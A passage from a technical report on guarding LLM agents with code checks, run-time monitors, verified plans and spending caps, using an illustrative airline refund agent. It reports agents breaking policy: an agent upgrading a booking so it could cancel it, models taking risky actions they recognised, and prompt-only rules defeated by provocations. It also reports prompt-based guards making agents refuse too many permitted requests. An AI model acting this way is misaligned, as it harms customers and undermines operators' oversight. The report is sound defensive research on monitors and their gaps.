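An exact rule can also depend on a fact that has to be inferred. The airline policy that Palumbo and colleagues wrote for FORGE blocks a booking with bags unless the customer requested bags. The monitor has to infer from the conversation whether the customer did, and a mistake there produces a wrong verdict even though the rule is correct. The airline could instead use a second language model to judge requests and explanations. Its verdicts would be model outputs too, so the airline could estimate how often they are wrong but couldn't prove that they never are.

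The 74% figure counts rules without weighting them by how much harm breaking them would cause, so the nine airline requirements that code can't enforce might account for most of the serious complaints or for hardly any.

Developers also leave many rules in the prompt that code could enforce. The *τ²-Bench* policy forbids cancelling a flight that has already flown, but the simulated airline's tools let the agent do it. When Hong and colleagues ran the benchmark, 52% of runs with GPT-4o broke a security or safety requirement, as did 20% of runs with GPT-5, a newer model from 2025.

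### Checks that cover only some paths

The guarantee for FORGE also depends on every relevant action passing through the monitor before it takes effect, a condition security engineers call complete mediation. The airline's storm tool violates this condition because it sends payments without the check that the chat applies.

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects for such problems. In 152 of them, the agent had several ways to do similar things. For example, an agent might be able to change a file through a file tool, a typed command or a plug-in, so a control on one route might not cover the others. Of these 152 projects, 93% had some form of approval or authorization, 70% isolated the agent's actions from the rest of the computer, and 66% had explicit permission rules. The researchers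 found that projects often applied these controls unevenly across equivalent routes.

Their counts show which controls a project's files contain, but not whether those controls work. They also didn't calculate how often their reviewers agreed, because the categories changed during the analysis. Their main recommendation, to attach each control to the thing it protects instead of to one interface, is still sensible. The airline would put the check for earlier refunds inside the payment service, where the chat agent, the storm tool and the call center's software would all have to pass it.

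A check can also lapse when a service it depends on fails. Suppose the service that confirms eligibility times out, and the airline's code treats the missing answer as a yes. Engineers call this failing open. The airline then issues a refund that nobody approved, even though the rule is correct and the check is on the right code path.

### What 40 systems check and what they need to check

Counting controls doesn't show whether they are sufficient. To measure that, Weng and colleagues needed a statement, independent of each program, of what that program should check. They studied 40 popular open-source agent systems with 13.4 million lines of code, and found 496 call sites, places where a program sends a request to a model and acts on the reply. Of the model outputs, 48% either influenced which operations the program ran next or were themselves run as code. In 73% of those cases, only the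 program or another model used the output, so no person saw it first.

Four language-model agents reconstructed the contracts, each with access to only part of the evidence:

- The specification agent read the code and described what the call had to achieve. Each statement had to remain true if developers replaced the current prompt, parser and checks.
- The derivation agent received only that description. It listed ways the call could fail and proposed constraints to prevent them, which became the expected contract.
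- The extraction agent received only the code and listed the constraints that the program actually had.
- The comparison agent received the description and both contracts, and judged whether the program fully met each expected constraint.

The derivation agent could add a constraint only if a concrete failure was possible without it, it rejected no legitimate reply, and the other constraints didn't already imply it. Weng and colleagues didn't show this agent the code because an analyst who reads the code first tends to miss what it omits. At the airline, the description might be "choose the next action that serves the customer's request". An analyst could derive from that alone the constraint that a cancellation must match a request the customer made, even though the airline's code doesn't include it.

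Three authors then reviewed the results, making 17,428 judgments. Two worked independently and the third settled their disagreements. They had no access to the code when they reviewed the expected contracts and checked whether the descriptions were neutral.

The researchers used the scale described earlier to grade each constraint as prompt-only, code-checked or capability-bound. Overall, programs enforced 78% of the constraints they had, either by checking them in code or by withholding a capability. The next table compares this figure with the share of expected constraints that the programs did not fully meet.

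| Phase | How programs implement their constraints | Expected constraints unmet |
|---|---|---|
| Before the call | 86% code-checked, 13% capability-bound | 62% |
| In the prompt | 67% prompt-only | 47% |
| After the call | 97% code-checked | 72% |
| All phases | 78% code-checked or capability-bound | 63% |

The largest shortfall is in postconditions, where programs use code checks most. Many programs check a reply's form but not whether its content is acceptable. For example, they might confirm that the reply names a tool but not that the tool was available.

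The contrast is sharper for whole call sites. Programs had code checks both before and after the call at 82% of sites, so an auditor who asked only whether checks existed would have passed most of these systems. But only 5.3% of sites (26 of 492) satisfied their entire expected contract, and the median site satisfied one third of it.

The 5.3% mostly follows from the 63%. The typical contract had about four constraints, and if programs met each one 37% of the time, independently, they would meet all four only about 2% of the time. The 63% is therefore more informative. It breaks down into 39% of expected constraints that programs enforced for only some values, conditions or paths, 15% that they omitted, 5% that they contradicted, and 4% that they enforced too late or too weakly.

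Higher stakes made little difference. Programs failed to meet 61% of expected constraints where model outputs steered them, compared with 66% elsewhere. Withholding a capability limits harm whatever the model returns, but programs did this for only 25% of the constraints where the expected contract called for it, and used a code check instead for 40%.

Several of the airline's problems are among the 1,697 gaps that Weng and colleagues list. They use "gap" to mean an expected constraint that a program did not fully meet. In 101 of the gaps, a check covered only the main path. In another 146, the program failed open, for example by substituting a default for an invalid reply.

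### How many gaps can cause harm

Weng and colleagues screened all 1,697 gaps by hand and excluded 83% because they had no security consequence. The largest excluded group, 716 gaps, arose before the model had replied. In another 303, some other check stopped the bad value. The remaining 290 gaps (17%) were technically exploitable, meaning a bad value could come from an attacker or a model error, reach the faulty code, and cause the program to act on that value.

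That percentage would be a poor guide for the airline, because the screening removed gaps that only caused a failed run or poorer output. For an airline, an unfinished refund or a garbled explanation is a failure even without a security breach.

Enforcing the missing constraint would have blocked or narrowed the harmful route for 114 of the 290 gaps. These reduced to 60 separate mechanisms, since several gaps can share one cause. The researchers rated 30 of them high or critical in severity. Of the 60 mechanisms, 22 could result from a model's own mistake, without an attacker.

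In tests, 38 of the 60 mechanisms triggered. Working checks stopped few of the other 22. In 15 cases, the model or a safety filter on its server declined to produce the bad value, and a different model might produce it. The tests used a single substitute model and tried up to ten wordings per mechanism, stopping at the first that worked. They show that these failures can happen, but not how likely they are.

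The researchers then wrote the smallest code change that would enforce each missing constraint. The changes ranged from 1 to 366 lines. They stopped the original case for all 38 mechanisms and a variation of it for 35, but closed only 23 mechanisms completely. A developer who retested only the original cases would have reported all 38 as closed.

The other 15 resisted for several reasons. Some needed a judgment about meaning that matching text patterns can't supply, which is also why the airline can't write a check that detects misleading explanations. Some relied on a sandbox (a restricted area for running code) that was inside the main program and had no hard boundary. Others needed infrastructure that a code change couldn't add, as the airline would if its payment provider offered no way to find out whether an earlier payment had gone through. In three cases, the remaining risk was outside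 the constraint or the developers had deliberately accepted it.

### Whether the expected contract is a fair standard

One objection to the 63% is that Weng and colleagues reconstructed the expected contracts themselves, and a demanding enough analyst could make any program look deficient. They concede that other analysts might admit slightly different constraints. But they reply that their admission rules exclude unnecessary constraints, that reviewers without access to the code checked every expected constraint, and that the tests on running systems confirm that some of the gaps matter.

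The reviewers' agreement on the expected contracts was 0.95 on one measure, where 1 is perfect, but 0.60 on Cohen's kappa, which is more widely used. Both measures correct for agreement by chance. Kappa can be low when reviewers give almost every item the same label, as they did here, so the lower figure is not especially worrying.

The study could also have erred in the systems' favor, because the specification agent had read the code. If its descriptions copied the code's choices, the expected contracts would have had the same omissions as the code. Reviewers flagged 48 descriptions as too close to the implementation, but excluding them changed the gap rate by less than one percentage point. Weng and colleagues add that 15% of the expected constraints had no counterpart in the code, so those constraints couldn't have been copied from it.

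These replies answer the objection about copying better than the one about excessive demands. An analyst who invented needless constraints would also find many with no counterpart in the code. All four agents ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so they may have overlooked the same rules, and any that the reviewers also missed would be absent from the expected contract. The 63% therefore measures distance from a carefully reasoned standard, and another team could reasonably get a different number. The 38 triggered mechanisms are stronger evidence because they are failures of running code and depend much less on anyone's idea of the ideal contract.

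### Testing for missing controls

Few projects have tests that would reveal such gaps. Dai and colleagues found conventional tests in 87.3% of their 157 projects and tests aimed at security or safety in 60.5%. Only eight (5.1%) had tests for prompt injection (instructions hidden in content that the agent reads) or similar attacks. A conventional test would catch a refund function that subtracts the wrong fee, but not an agent that cancels a trip because a customer asked about the price.

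Dai and colleagues recommend giving every powerful route a test that fails when someone removes the required control. The airline could switch off the check for earlier refunds in a test copy of its system and see whether the tests for each route fail. If the storm tool's tests give the same result with the check on or off, either the tool never used the check or no test covers it. This method can't uncover the missing rule about consent, because there is no control to remove. To find that rule, someone would have to derive a contract from a description of the agent's job, without looking at the code. The airline could then use the same contract to judge its test results.

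## What plan verification and run-time checks prove

After writing a rule, the airline still has to make the agent follow it. The easiest way is to put the rule in the prompt, but a model can correctly identify an action as dangerous and still take it.

### Knowing a rule and following it

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, measured this gap in nine models, from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They ran agents in a simulator where a language model plays the part of the tools, and collected 328 distinct runs in which an agent did something risky. For example, an agent asked to free up disk space might delete files without checking whether they mattered. The researchers turned each run into three tests:

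| Test | What the model had to do | Range of pass rates | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Say whether a short description of the action was risky | 98.5–99.7% | 99.3% |
| Identification | Say whether the full trace was risky | 60.4–88.4% | 78.2% |
| Execution | Continue safely from just before the risky action | 4.9–25.6% | 13.3% |

Every test came from a run that had already gone wrong, so the last row doesn't show that agents act dangerously in most of their work. The first two rows may overstate how well the models recognize risk, because the right answer was always "yes, this is risky" and a model that always said yes would have scored 100%. All nine models are also old now. But these limitations don't easily explain the gap between the second and third rows. The same models that recognized a risk in a finished trace usually went on to take it themselves.

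Safety instructions in the prompt raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate on the execution test from 18.3% to 55.2%, and DeepSeek-R1's from 15.6% to 69.2%. When Tang and colleagues also had a second copy of the model criticize each proposed action, the best pass rate was 79.6%. These measures lowered the failure rate on the test, but they don't guarantee that it will stay below any given level.

Newer models also break rules in their prompts. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a shop's policy that refunds must go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. A simulated customer who had paid by credit card asked for a refund through PayPal, and the model tried to send it there.

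### How a run-time monitor decides

A run-time monitor doesn't depend on the model's willingness to follow a rule. Suppose the airline's agent has called pay_refund for booking K7P2, the tool has timed out, and the agent proposes the same call again. (The airline and its figures remain illustrative.) The airline has a rule that no refund may follow another on the same booking unless the payment service has reported that the earlier one failed. The monitor then works in four steps:

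1. It intercepts the proposed call before the call reaches the payment service.
2. It adds the call to a copy of the trace and leaves the result blank.
3. It evaluates every rule on the extended trace. Here it finds two refunds on K7P2 and no report that the first one failed.
4. It blocks the call, discards the copy and tells the model which rule the call would have broken. If every rule had held, it would have let the tool run and then recorded the result.

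If σ is the trace so far and c is the proposed call, the monitor allows c only if σ followed by c satisfies every rule. If the monitor blocks c, the model can query the payment service about the first refund.

### The theorem and its premises

The monitor guarantees that no executed trace breaks a written prohibition, provided that every tool call passes through the monitor, it evaluates the rules correctly, and the tools return accurate results.

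The proof is by induction on the length of the trace. An empty trace breaks no such rule. Only calls that the monitor allows can extend the trace, and it allows a call only if the extended trace would still break no rule. So the trace never breaks one, however long it gets. This is Hoare's rule for loops, and it can be used for an agent because the monitor checks each call after the model has answered and before the tool acts.

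None of the theorem's premises is about the model, so the theorem holds even if the model is weak, the model is a new version or a customer has tricked it. If the premises are true, the probability of a violation is zero, whereas a prompt can only make it small. But the airline has to establish the premises separately, and any of them could be false.

The storm tool violates the first premise because it pays refunds without going through the chat's checks. The second premise can fail when two refunds on one booking reach the monitor at the same moment. If the monitor checks both against the same trace, each appears to be the only refund, and both go through. To prevent this, the monitor has to check a call and reserve its place in the trace as a single step.

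The third premise is false if the search for fare rules returns last year's page, which lists no fee. The monitor then approves a $420 refund, and the trace conforms even though the customer has received $60 too much.

The theorem also covers only rules that the monitor can evaluate before the tool runs. The airline can check beforehand that a refund names the right card, but can learn only afterwards whether the payment service used that card. If it didn't, the monitor can stop the agent from acting further, but the money has already been sent.

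### Why a monitor cannot make the agent finish

In 2000 the computer scientist Fred Schneider showed that a monitor that only watches a run and halts it can enforce safety properties but no others. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, apply his idea to tool calls.

A run-time monitor has to decide from the trace so far, so it is justified in halting a run only if no continuation could satisfy the specification. This is true after an overpayment but never while a refund is still outstanding, when halting the agent would prevent it from issuing the refund.

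Adding a deadline turns the duty to pay into a safety property, but a monitor that can only block calls can't prevent the deadline from passing or make the model propose the payment. It can report the missed deadline to a person.

ContrAgent, a system built by Xiao and colleagues, illustrates the limits of run-time monitoring. If a rule requires a confirmation message at some point after each refund, ContrAgent marks the message as pending, reminds the agent at the end of the session, and records a failure if the agent never sends it. If a rule requires the message as the very next action, ContrAgent blocks every other action until the agent sends it, but the agent may still stop without doing so.

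The airline could have its own code pay the refund once the customer has confirmed and the booking is cancelled. Because an ordinary program would then handle this last step, engineers could prove that the payment follows, provided the payment service works.

### Proving a plan before the agent acts

A monitor that checks one call at a time can also allow a step that leaves the agent unable to finish its task. Suppose a customer wants to cancel a trip and put the refund toward a new one. The rules allow the agent to cancel the old booking, so the monitor correctly lets it. The agent then tries to pay for the new trip with a refund that hasn't cleared, which the rules forbid. The monitor correctly blocks the purchase, and the customer is left without a ticket.

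He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, try to avoid this by checking the whole plan first. Their system, Soteria, begins with rules written as formulas over traces. The airline domain of *τ²-Bench* forbids cancelling a reservation after any of its flights has departed, and Soteria expresses the required check as:

∀c: Cancel. ∃c′: No-Flown. c′ ≺ c and c′.booking = c.booking and c′.result = true

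The rule requires every cancellation c to follow an earlier call c′ to the tool No-Flown, for the same booking, that confirmed no flight has departed. Another rule requires the refund amount to depend on data from an earlier lookup of the reservation. This stops the agent from inventing a figure, but it doesn't check the calculation, so a refund of $420 copied from the booking without subtracting the fee would satisfy it.

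A language model then writes a plan in a small programming language. The plan is a guarded transition system, which is essentially a flowchart. Its states are stages of the procedure, each transition makes at most one tool call, and its guards are conditions that decide which transition the agent may take. One plan for cancelling a reservation looked up the booking, calculated the hours since the customer made it, cancelled it if 24 hours or less had passed, and otherwise refused.

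Soteria turns the plan into verification conditions, logical formulas that must be true for the plan to be correct, and passes them to an automated verifier called Dafny. For each state s, Soteria works out a formula Σ(s) that describes everything the plan's variables could be when the agent gets there. It builds this from the guards on the way and from what the tools promise to return. Dafny then tries to prove three things:

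- **Every call meets its tool's precondition.** If g is the guard on a call and P is the tool's precondition, then Σ(s) and g together must imply P.
- **The plan never gets stuck.** If the guards leaving a state are g₁ to gₙ, then Σ(s) must imply that at least one of them is true. The guards "24 hours or less" and "more than 24 hours" pass. Had the planner written "less than 24" and "more than 24", a booking exactly 24 hours old would have had nowhere to go. Soteria also rejects states that no run could reach.
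- **Every route through the plan obeys the policy.** For this proof, Soteria adds a numbered log of the calls made to each tool. At every end state, each rule must hold for the logs that lead there.

The cancellation plan failed the last of these. On the route that cancels, the log of cancellations has one entry, but the log of No-Flown calls is empty. The rule requires an entry in the No-Flown log that came before the cancellation, so Dafny reports an error before the agent has called any tool. Soteria then reports the failed rule to the planner. The corrected plan checks the flown status before it checks the booking's age.

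The planner can reuse sub-plans that Dafny has already verified, such as one for cancellations and one for refunds, relying only on their contracts. With sub-plans, GPT-5.4-mini produced a fully verified plan within eight retries in 65 of 68 planning rounds on the airline tasks, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

### Recovering from a blocked call

Proving that a plan satisfies the rules does not guarantee that the agent will follow the plan. In Soteria's usual mode, the model carrying out the task is shown the remaining steps as a flowchart but can choose any tool. A run-time monitor therefore checks each call against the same rules. If the model tries to cancel before checking for departed flights, the monitor blocks the call and reports the missing check. The model then calls No-Flown, receives "true" and retries the cancellation, which the monitor now allows.

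A stricter mode permits only the calls in the verified plan. That would suit a high-stakes workflow, but it also blocks harmless requests. If a customer asks about a second booking when the plan allows only the cancellation, the agent can't look it up. The looser mode allows the lookup because no rule forbids it.

In its looser mode, Soteria proceeds with the best partly verified plan if the planner runs out of retries. The guarantee in that mode therefore comes from the monitor, and an experiment by He and colleagues supports this. On the airline tasks, agents with verified plans and sub-plans but no monitor completed 80% of runs without a violation using GPT-5.4-mini, and 58% using Gemini 3 Flash. Adding the monitor raised both figures to 100%.

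### What 100% conformance measures

The full evaluation ran four models on 207 tasks from three benchmarks. It compared Soteria with a prompt with no other protection, a language model that judged each call, and two monitors that check rules at run time. Soteria's conformance was 100% throughout, and no alternative exceeded 93%. For each model and benchmark, Soteria's rate of completing tasks without a violation was also 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than the best alternative's.

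The conformance figure is almost a consequence of the design, because the monitor blocks any call that would break a rule and the researchers then count the runs that broke one. The 207 tasks are useful for finding bugs in the monitor or ways around it, but they don't provide the guarantee and couldn't replace it.

Rules that require a later action are an exception. For example, Toolathlon, one of the benchmarks, requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. Soteria proves that its plans include this step and checks at the end whether the agent did it. But the model can depart from the plan, and no monitor can force it to read the file. Perfect conformance to such rules was therefore observed in these runs but not proved.

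An agent can also conform to its rules and still cause harm. In one airline task, an unprotected agent upgraded a reservation to business class so that it would qualify for cancellation, then cancelled it without checking for departed flights. Soteria would have blocked that cancellation. But neither of its two cancellation rules would stop an agent that made the upgrade, looked up the reservation again and then checked for departed flights. That trace would conform to the rules as written, although He and colleagues call the upgrade a workaround that the policy doesn't permit.

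Task completion is the more informative result because the monitor doesn't determine it. The table shows the strongest model in the study, Claude Opus 4.6:

| Benchmark | Completed, prompt only | Completed without a violation, prompt only | Completed with Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50 tasks) | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail (114 tasks) | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon (43 tasks) | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

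The gain is large in the first two rows. The unprotected agent often gathered everything it needed for a retail request and then handed the customer to a person, whereas the plan specified which action to take. On Toolathlon, though, both Opus and Claude Haiku 4.5 completed fewer tasks with Soteria than without it. He and colleagues conclude that agents needn't trade safety for usefulness. That holds if a task completed with a violation counts as a failure, but an operator who tolerates some of those violations does face a trade-off.

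These results also come from a single attempt at each task. When the researchers repeated the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini and a smaller planning budget, Soteria completed an average of 50.8% without a violation. AgentSpec, a simpler monitor from Wang, Poskitt and Sun's *AgentSpec* (2025), completed 48.0%. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, so Soteria's advantage in completed tasks may be small with that model. The difference in conformance was clearer, with 100% for Soteria and 91.2% for AgentSpec.

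Planning is expensive too. On the airline tasks, Opus cost $0.80 a task with Soteria and $0.32 without it. At 10,000 requests a day, the difference would be about $4,800 a day, which the airline would have to weigh against the overpayments Soteria prevents.

He and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs assume accurate descriptions of the tools, and that Dafny may fail to finish some proofs. Plans also can't contain loops. People still have to write or check the rules, which took a few hours for each benchmark. The researchers corrected some wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones while auditing the results, so the final rules partly reflect what the audit found. A test on new tasks, with the rules fixed in advance, would better show how complete they are.

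### How other systems divide the work

Several systems apply the same theorem to different kinds of rules and at different moments:

| System | What it checks | When |
|---|---|---|
| Soteria | The plan, then each call against the trace | Before the first call and before every later one |
| ContrAgent | Each call and the trace against rules about order, number and amount | Before each call, or afterwards on a recorded trace |
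| AgentSpec | Conditions that the user attaches to an event | Before an action, when the surroundings change, or when the agent finishes |
| Agent-C | Each call against the trace and the tools' current records | While the model is writing the call |
| VeriGuard | Code that a language model has written to enforce a policy | Before anyone uses the code |

AgentSpec's rules are the easiest to read. Each names a trigger, a condition and a response, such as "before a transfer, if the recipient isn't a family member, ask the user". The response can also be to stop, to take a predefined action, or to have the model examine its own decision. Stopping guarantees that the rule is enforced whatever the model does, but self-examination depends on the model's judgment.

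AgentSpec fell short of 100% in Soteria's evaluation, even though the theorem applies to any monitor. The likely reason is that He and colleagues had to rewrite their formulas as triggers and conditions, and some rules lost part of their meaning. A monitor guarantees only the rules that its language can express. Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules for household robots. When those rules flagged a hazard, they were right about 96% of the time, but they caught only 71% of the hazards.

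Agent-C, the system of Kamath and colleagues, acts earlier than the others. It translates each rule into a formula and uses a solver to test whether a call would break it. With an open model, it can test a partly written call and, if the call would break a rule, have the model generate a different argument. Commercial providers don't give outsiders that much control, so Agent-C has their models generate a new call instead. It can also query the tools' records directly. In the PayPal case, it compared the proposed payment method with the one on the order, and the agent then passed the customer to a person.

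Agent-C raised conformance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. As with Soteria, the 100% results follow from the design. The share of tasks completed in line with the policy also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5, so the checks didn't make the agents less useful in these tests.

*VeriGuard* (2025) addresses a different premise. According to Xiao and colleagues, a language model writes the code that will enforce a policy, and a verifier proves the code correct before use. The proof therefore covers this monitoring code, not the agent's plan. This would help an airline that had a model write its checks, because a mistake in a check can invalidate the whole guarantee.

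ContrAgent separates what the agent must do from what its environment must provide. A contract might assume that the airline's policy service returns valid authorizations and require the agent to stay within them. If a refund goes wrong, the record shows whether the agent or the service was at fault. However, the system can only test an assumption if violations of it show up in the data, so it would accept an authorization that looks valid but is false.

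The evidence for ContrAgent is more independent than for most of these systems, because the benchmark has its own labels for which requests an agent should refuse. Xiao and colleagues tested it with Gemini 2.5 Flash on customer-service procedures in seven fields, including banking and healthcare:

| Protection | Permitted requests completed | Forbidden requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
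| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The prompt and the judge kept the agent safe mainly by making it refuse too much. With a weaker model, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden requests, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%, as one would expect from the theorem. ContrAgent's completion rate fell to 68%, but the theorem doesn't cover completion.

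In a second test, the researchers replayed 5,435 recorded traces that the benchmark classes as unsafe, and their contracts caught only about 75%. Correcting the most influential piece of information that the contracts read from the traces raised this figure by just 0.3 percentage points. They conclude that the rest of the gap comes from rules the contracts don't contain. A monitor that enforces its contracts perfectly can therefore still miss about a quarter of the unsafe traces.

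### Removing the check

*From Prompts to Contracts* (Ahn and Kim, 2026) tests whether an agent still needs a monitor as models get better at following instructions. Its agent writes investment briefings about Korean companies, and must not recommend buying or selling shares or reveal internal records. Ordinary code checks each answer before the reader sees it. If the answer fails, the program discards it and fills in a template from approved facts.

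All versions used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, and differed only in their protection. Each version answered the same 120 requests, 30 of which were designed to provoke a violation. No violation reached the reader with the code check in place, but all 30 provocations succeeded when the same rules were only in the prompt. The 90 ordinary requests produced no violations either way, so a test without hostile requests would have shown no benefit from the check.

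A third version used a separate filter that could redact or refuse an answer but had no template to fall back on. It also stopped every violation, but only 88 of its 120 answers were useful, compared with all 120 for the original design. The original did better because its template lets ordinary code complete the task when the model can't.

The study is small, and its check looks for recommendation-style wording, so a recommendation in unusual words might get through. Ahn and Kim also ran the design with three models, 270 times in all. The checks enforced by code, which keep forbidden text from the reader, passed every time. They couldn't make the models write complete answers, though, and 72 answers failed some other requirement, such as citing the right facts.

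### Guarantees about the world outside the software

All these guarantees concern tool calls or text. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a much broader, quantitative guarantee about an AI system's effects, built from three parts. A world model describes how the system's surroundings respond to it, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification in that world model. The result could be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation. Such a limit is close to what this report calls a bounded-risk claim.

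The skeptical case is that such a guarantee is only as good as the world model. Suppose a verifier proves that the probability of a violation is at most ε in the model. If the model's probability for any event can be off by as much as δ, then

P(violation in reality) ≤ ε + δ

The proof establishes ε, but someone has to estimate δ by comparing the model with the world. For the harms people worry about most, such as an AI system helping to cause an epidemic or misleading millions of people, an adequate model would need to cover biology or human belief, and nobody has a model of either that would justify a small δ. On this view, a tiny proven ε could do harm because people may mistake a guess for a proven result.

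*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* anticipates part of this objection. A world model need not be complete, because the detail it needs depends on the specification and the use. It can also err on the side of caution by allowing for more possibilities than the world contains. And its builders can use several models, or a probability distribution over models, instead of relying on one.

The later monitors show that this reply works in narrow settings. Soteria's world model is its list of tool contracts. Its monitor allows for anything customers might write or the language model might answer, without predicting either. This caution has little downside, because the monitor can block a bad call whatever led to it. Soteria has to describe only a few database tools correctly, and it halts the run if a tool returns something its contract rules out.

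This approach can limit overpayments if the airline has accurate fares and a reliable payment service, both of which it can audit. It doesn't extend to limiting how often refund explanations mislead customers, because the airline would need to predict what customers believe after reading them. If it allowed for every possible belief, the agent couldn't say anything. The skeptics' argument is therefore strong for this kind of harm but weak for refund amounts.

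## Capping the loss from a failure

A monitor can block a payment that breaks a written rule, but code can't check some of the conditions in the airline's rules, such as whether a customer really asked for compensation. For these, the airline can accept that the agent will make mistakes and limit how much a mistake can cost. It can do this without estimating how often the model errs.

The strictest restriction is to remove a tool. An agent without pay_refund can't pay a wrong refund. However, Weng and colleagues found that developers seldom withhold capabilities even where they should. An agent that keeps pay_refund needs a numerical cap on refunds.

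### A daily refund limit

Suppose the agent pays 1,200 refunds a day averaging $350, or $420,000 in total, and the airline sets a hard limit of $500,000. (These figures are illustrative too.) The payment service keeps the running total, outside the model. Before each refund, it adds the amount to the day's total and rejects the payment if the sum would exceed the limit. Wrong refunds are a subset of all refunds, so

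wrong refunds ≤ all refunds ≤ $500,000

This is true whether the model errs once in a million requests or every time, even if customers trick the model. The airline can state the bound without specifying a confidence level or an operating distribution.

A cap rules out a catastrophic loss, but it doesn't make ordinary errors less frequent. This one is so loose that it would not have stopped either of the two agents compared earlier, which each overpaid by $6,000 a day.

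Smaller caps give tighter bounds. If goodwill compensation normally comes to $2,000 a day, a separate daily limit of $3,000 caps each day's loss from misjudging who asked for it. An hourly limit gives staff time to react. If the agent can pay at most $40,000 in any clock hour and staff stop a fault within two hours, the fault can span parts of three clock hours and cost at most $120,000.

These limits cover only money paid out. A faulty agent could still cancel the wrong trips. It could also use up the day's limit by mid-morning, and customers with valid claims would then have to wait.

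### What the limit assumes

The bound holds only if the airline has implemented the limit correctly, the limit covers every payment path, and the agent can't reset it.

Simple implementation errors can make a spending cap ineffective. In version 0.0.3 of *Concordat* (2026), a framework for building agents, an agent could hand part of its budget to another agent, and the software accepted negative amounts, so handing over −$100 raised the giver's allowance by $100. The same version also failed to enforce a dollar budget once it was exhausted. The developers fixed both errors in the next version.

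The storm tool would violate the second assumption if its payments didn't count toward the total. Even a deliberately allowed path can be a problem. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic favors fixed limits over reliance on prompts, but had to revise its designs after failures along permitted network routes.

The third assumption fails if the agent has a general database tool that can edit the stored total. The airline has to keep the total where none of the agent's tools can edit it.

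### Agent Contracts

Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, extend caps to everything an agent consumes. They cite a report of two agents that asked each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. Their contract has seven components:

| Component | What it fixes |
|---|---|
| Inputs (I) | What the agent receives |
| Outputs (O) | The form and minimum quality of its result |
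| Skills (S) | The tools and knowledge it may use |
| Resources (R) | A budget for each resource, such as tokens, calls or dollars |
| Time (T) | When the contract starts and how long it lasts |
| Success criteria (Φ) | Weighted conditions that the result must meet |
| Termination conditions (Ψ) | Events that end the work, successful or not |

Skills and resources do most to limit loss. When an agent delegates work, the budgets b₁ to bₙ that it gives its sub-agents must fit within its own budget B:

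b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B

If every sub-agent stays within its share, their total can't exceed B. Suppose the airline's main agent has $900 left for storm compensation and delegates to three sub-agents. Without the rule, it could give each a $900 limit, and together they could spend $2,700 without any of them exceeding its limit. Ye and Tan suggest holding back a reserve of 10–15%. A 10% reserve leaves $810, or $270 each. A sub-agent that needs to pay $360 must get the other $90 from the reserve or from money another sub-agent returns unspent.

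In the first experiment, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another tested it and requested changes. Contracts limited each pair to 50,000 tokens and three rounds, and told the agents how much budget remained. Pairs without contracts had six rounds and no token limit. Contracts cut average use by 90%, from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The reported variance is too small for any contracted run to have reached 50,000 tokens, so the reduction must have come from the other limits or the reminders. The success rate fell from 60.0% to 52.9%, or five fewer problems. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real decline.

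The second experiment tested delegation on 50 research topics, with three agents working in sequence. Ye and Tan report no violations of the budget rule. In one trial, however, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the system halted it. Ye and Tan acknowledge that this happened because a program can count the tokens used by a model call only after the call ends. A contract can therefore prevent the next call but not an overrun in the current one. The airline's limit doesn't have this weakness because the payment service can check the amount of a refund before paying it.

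The other two experiments also concerned computing resources. In 24 crisis-communication tasks, contracts reduced token use by 23% with no significant change in quality. One agent without a contract got stuck in a loop and submitted nothing. On 50 logic puzzles, success rose from 70% under the tightest settings to 86% under the loosest. None of the four experiments tested a limit on harm to anyone outside the system.

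### Overspending a shared budget

Sub-agents that share a budget can overspend it through the same timing problem that lets two simultaneous refunds past a monitor. If $900 remains and three sub-agents each check the balance before any of them pays $360, all three payments go through and total $1,080.

Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, reproduced this with model costs. Three sub-agents shared a budget of 60 units. Each estimated that its call would cost 31 units and found enough left in the budget. Each call actually cost 23, so in every one of the 30 trials they spent 69 units, 9 over budget. The overspend never occurred when a lock made each sub-agent reserve its estimated cost before the next could check the budget. The trials were nearly deterministic, so they show how the overspend happens but not how often it happens in practice. Khan also collected 63 reported incidents of agents overrunning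 budgets, but from projects chosen partly because they had such reports.

A lost reply can defeat even a correct allocation. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, describe a budget of two payments, one each for workers A and B:

1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends its payment, but the reply gets lost.
3. The controller assumes that A failed and returns A's allowance to the shared budget.
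4. B spends that allowance.
5. A's original payment goes through.

The workers have now made three payments on a budget of two. The remedy is to keep counting an uncertain payment against the budget until the payment service confirms whether it went through. Zhu and Wang prove that their version keeps spending within the budget if every payment passes through one trusted gateway and the gateway's records are sound. If nobody can establish whether a payment went through, its share of the budget may stay locked forever. The airline would have to count the timed-out refund on K7P2 toward the daily limit even though nobody knows yet whether the customer received it.

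### Delaying and undoing actions

The airline can also limit loss by making actions reversible. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts tool calls into five classes. The airline examples here are invented.

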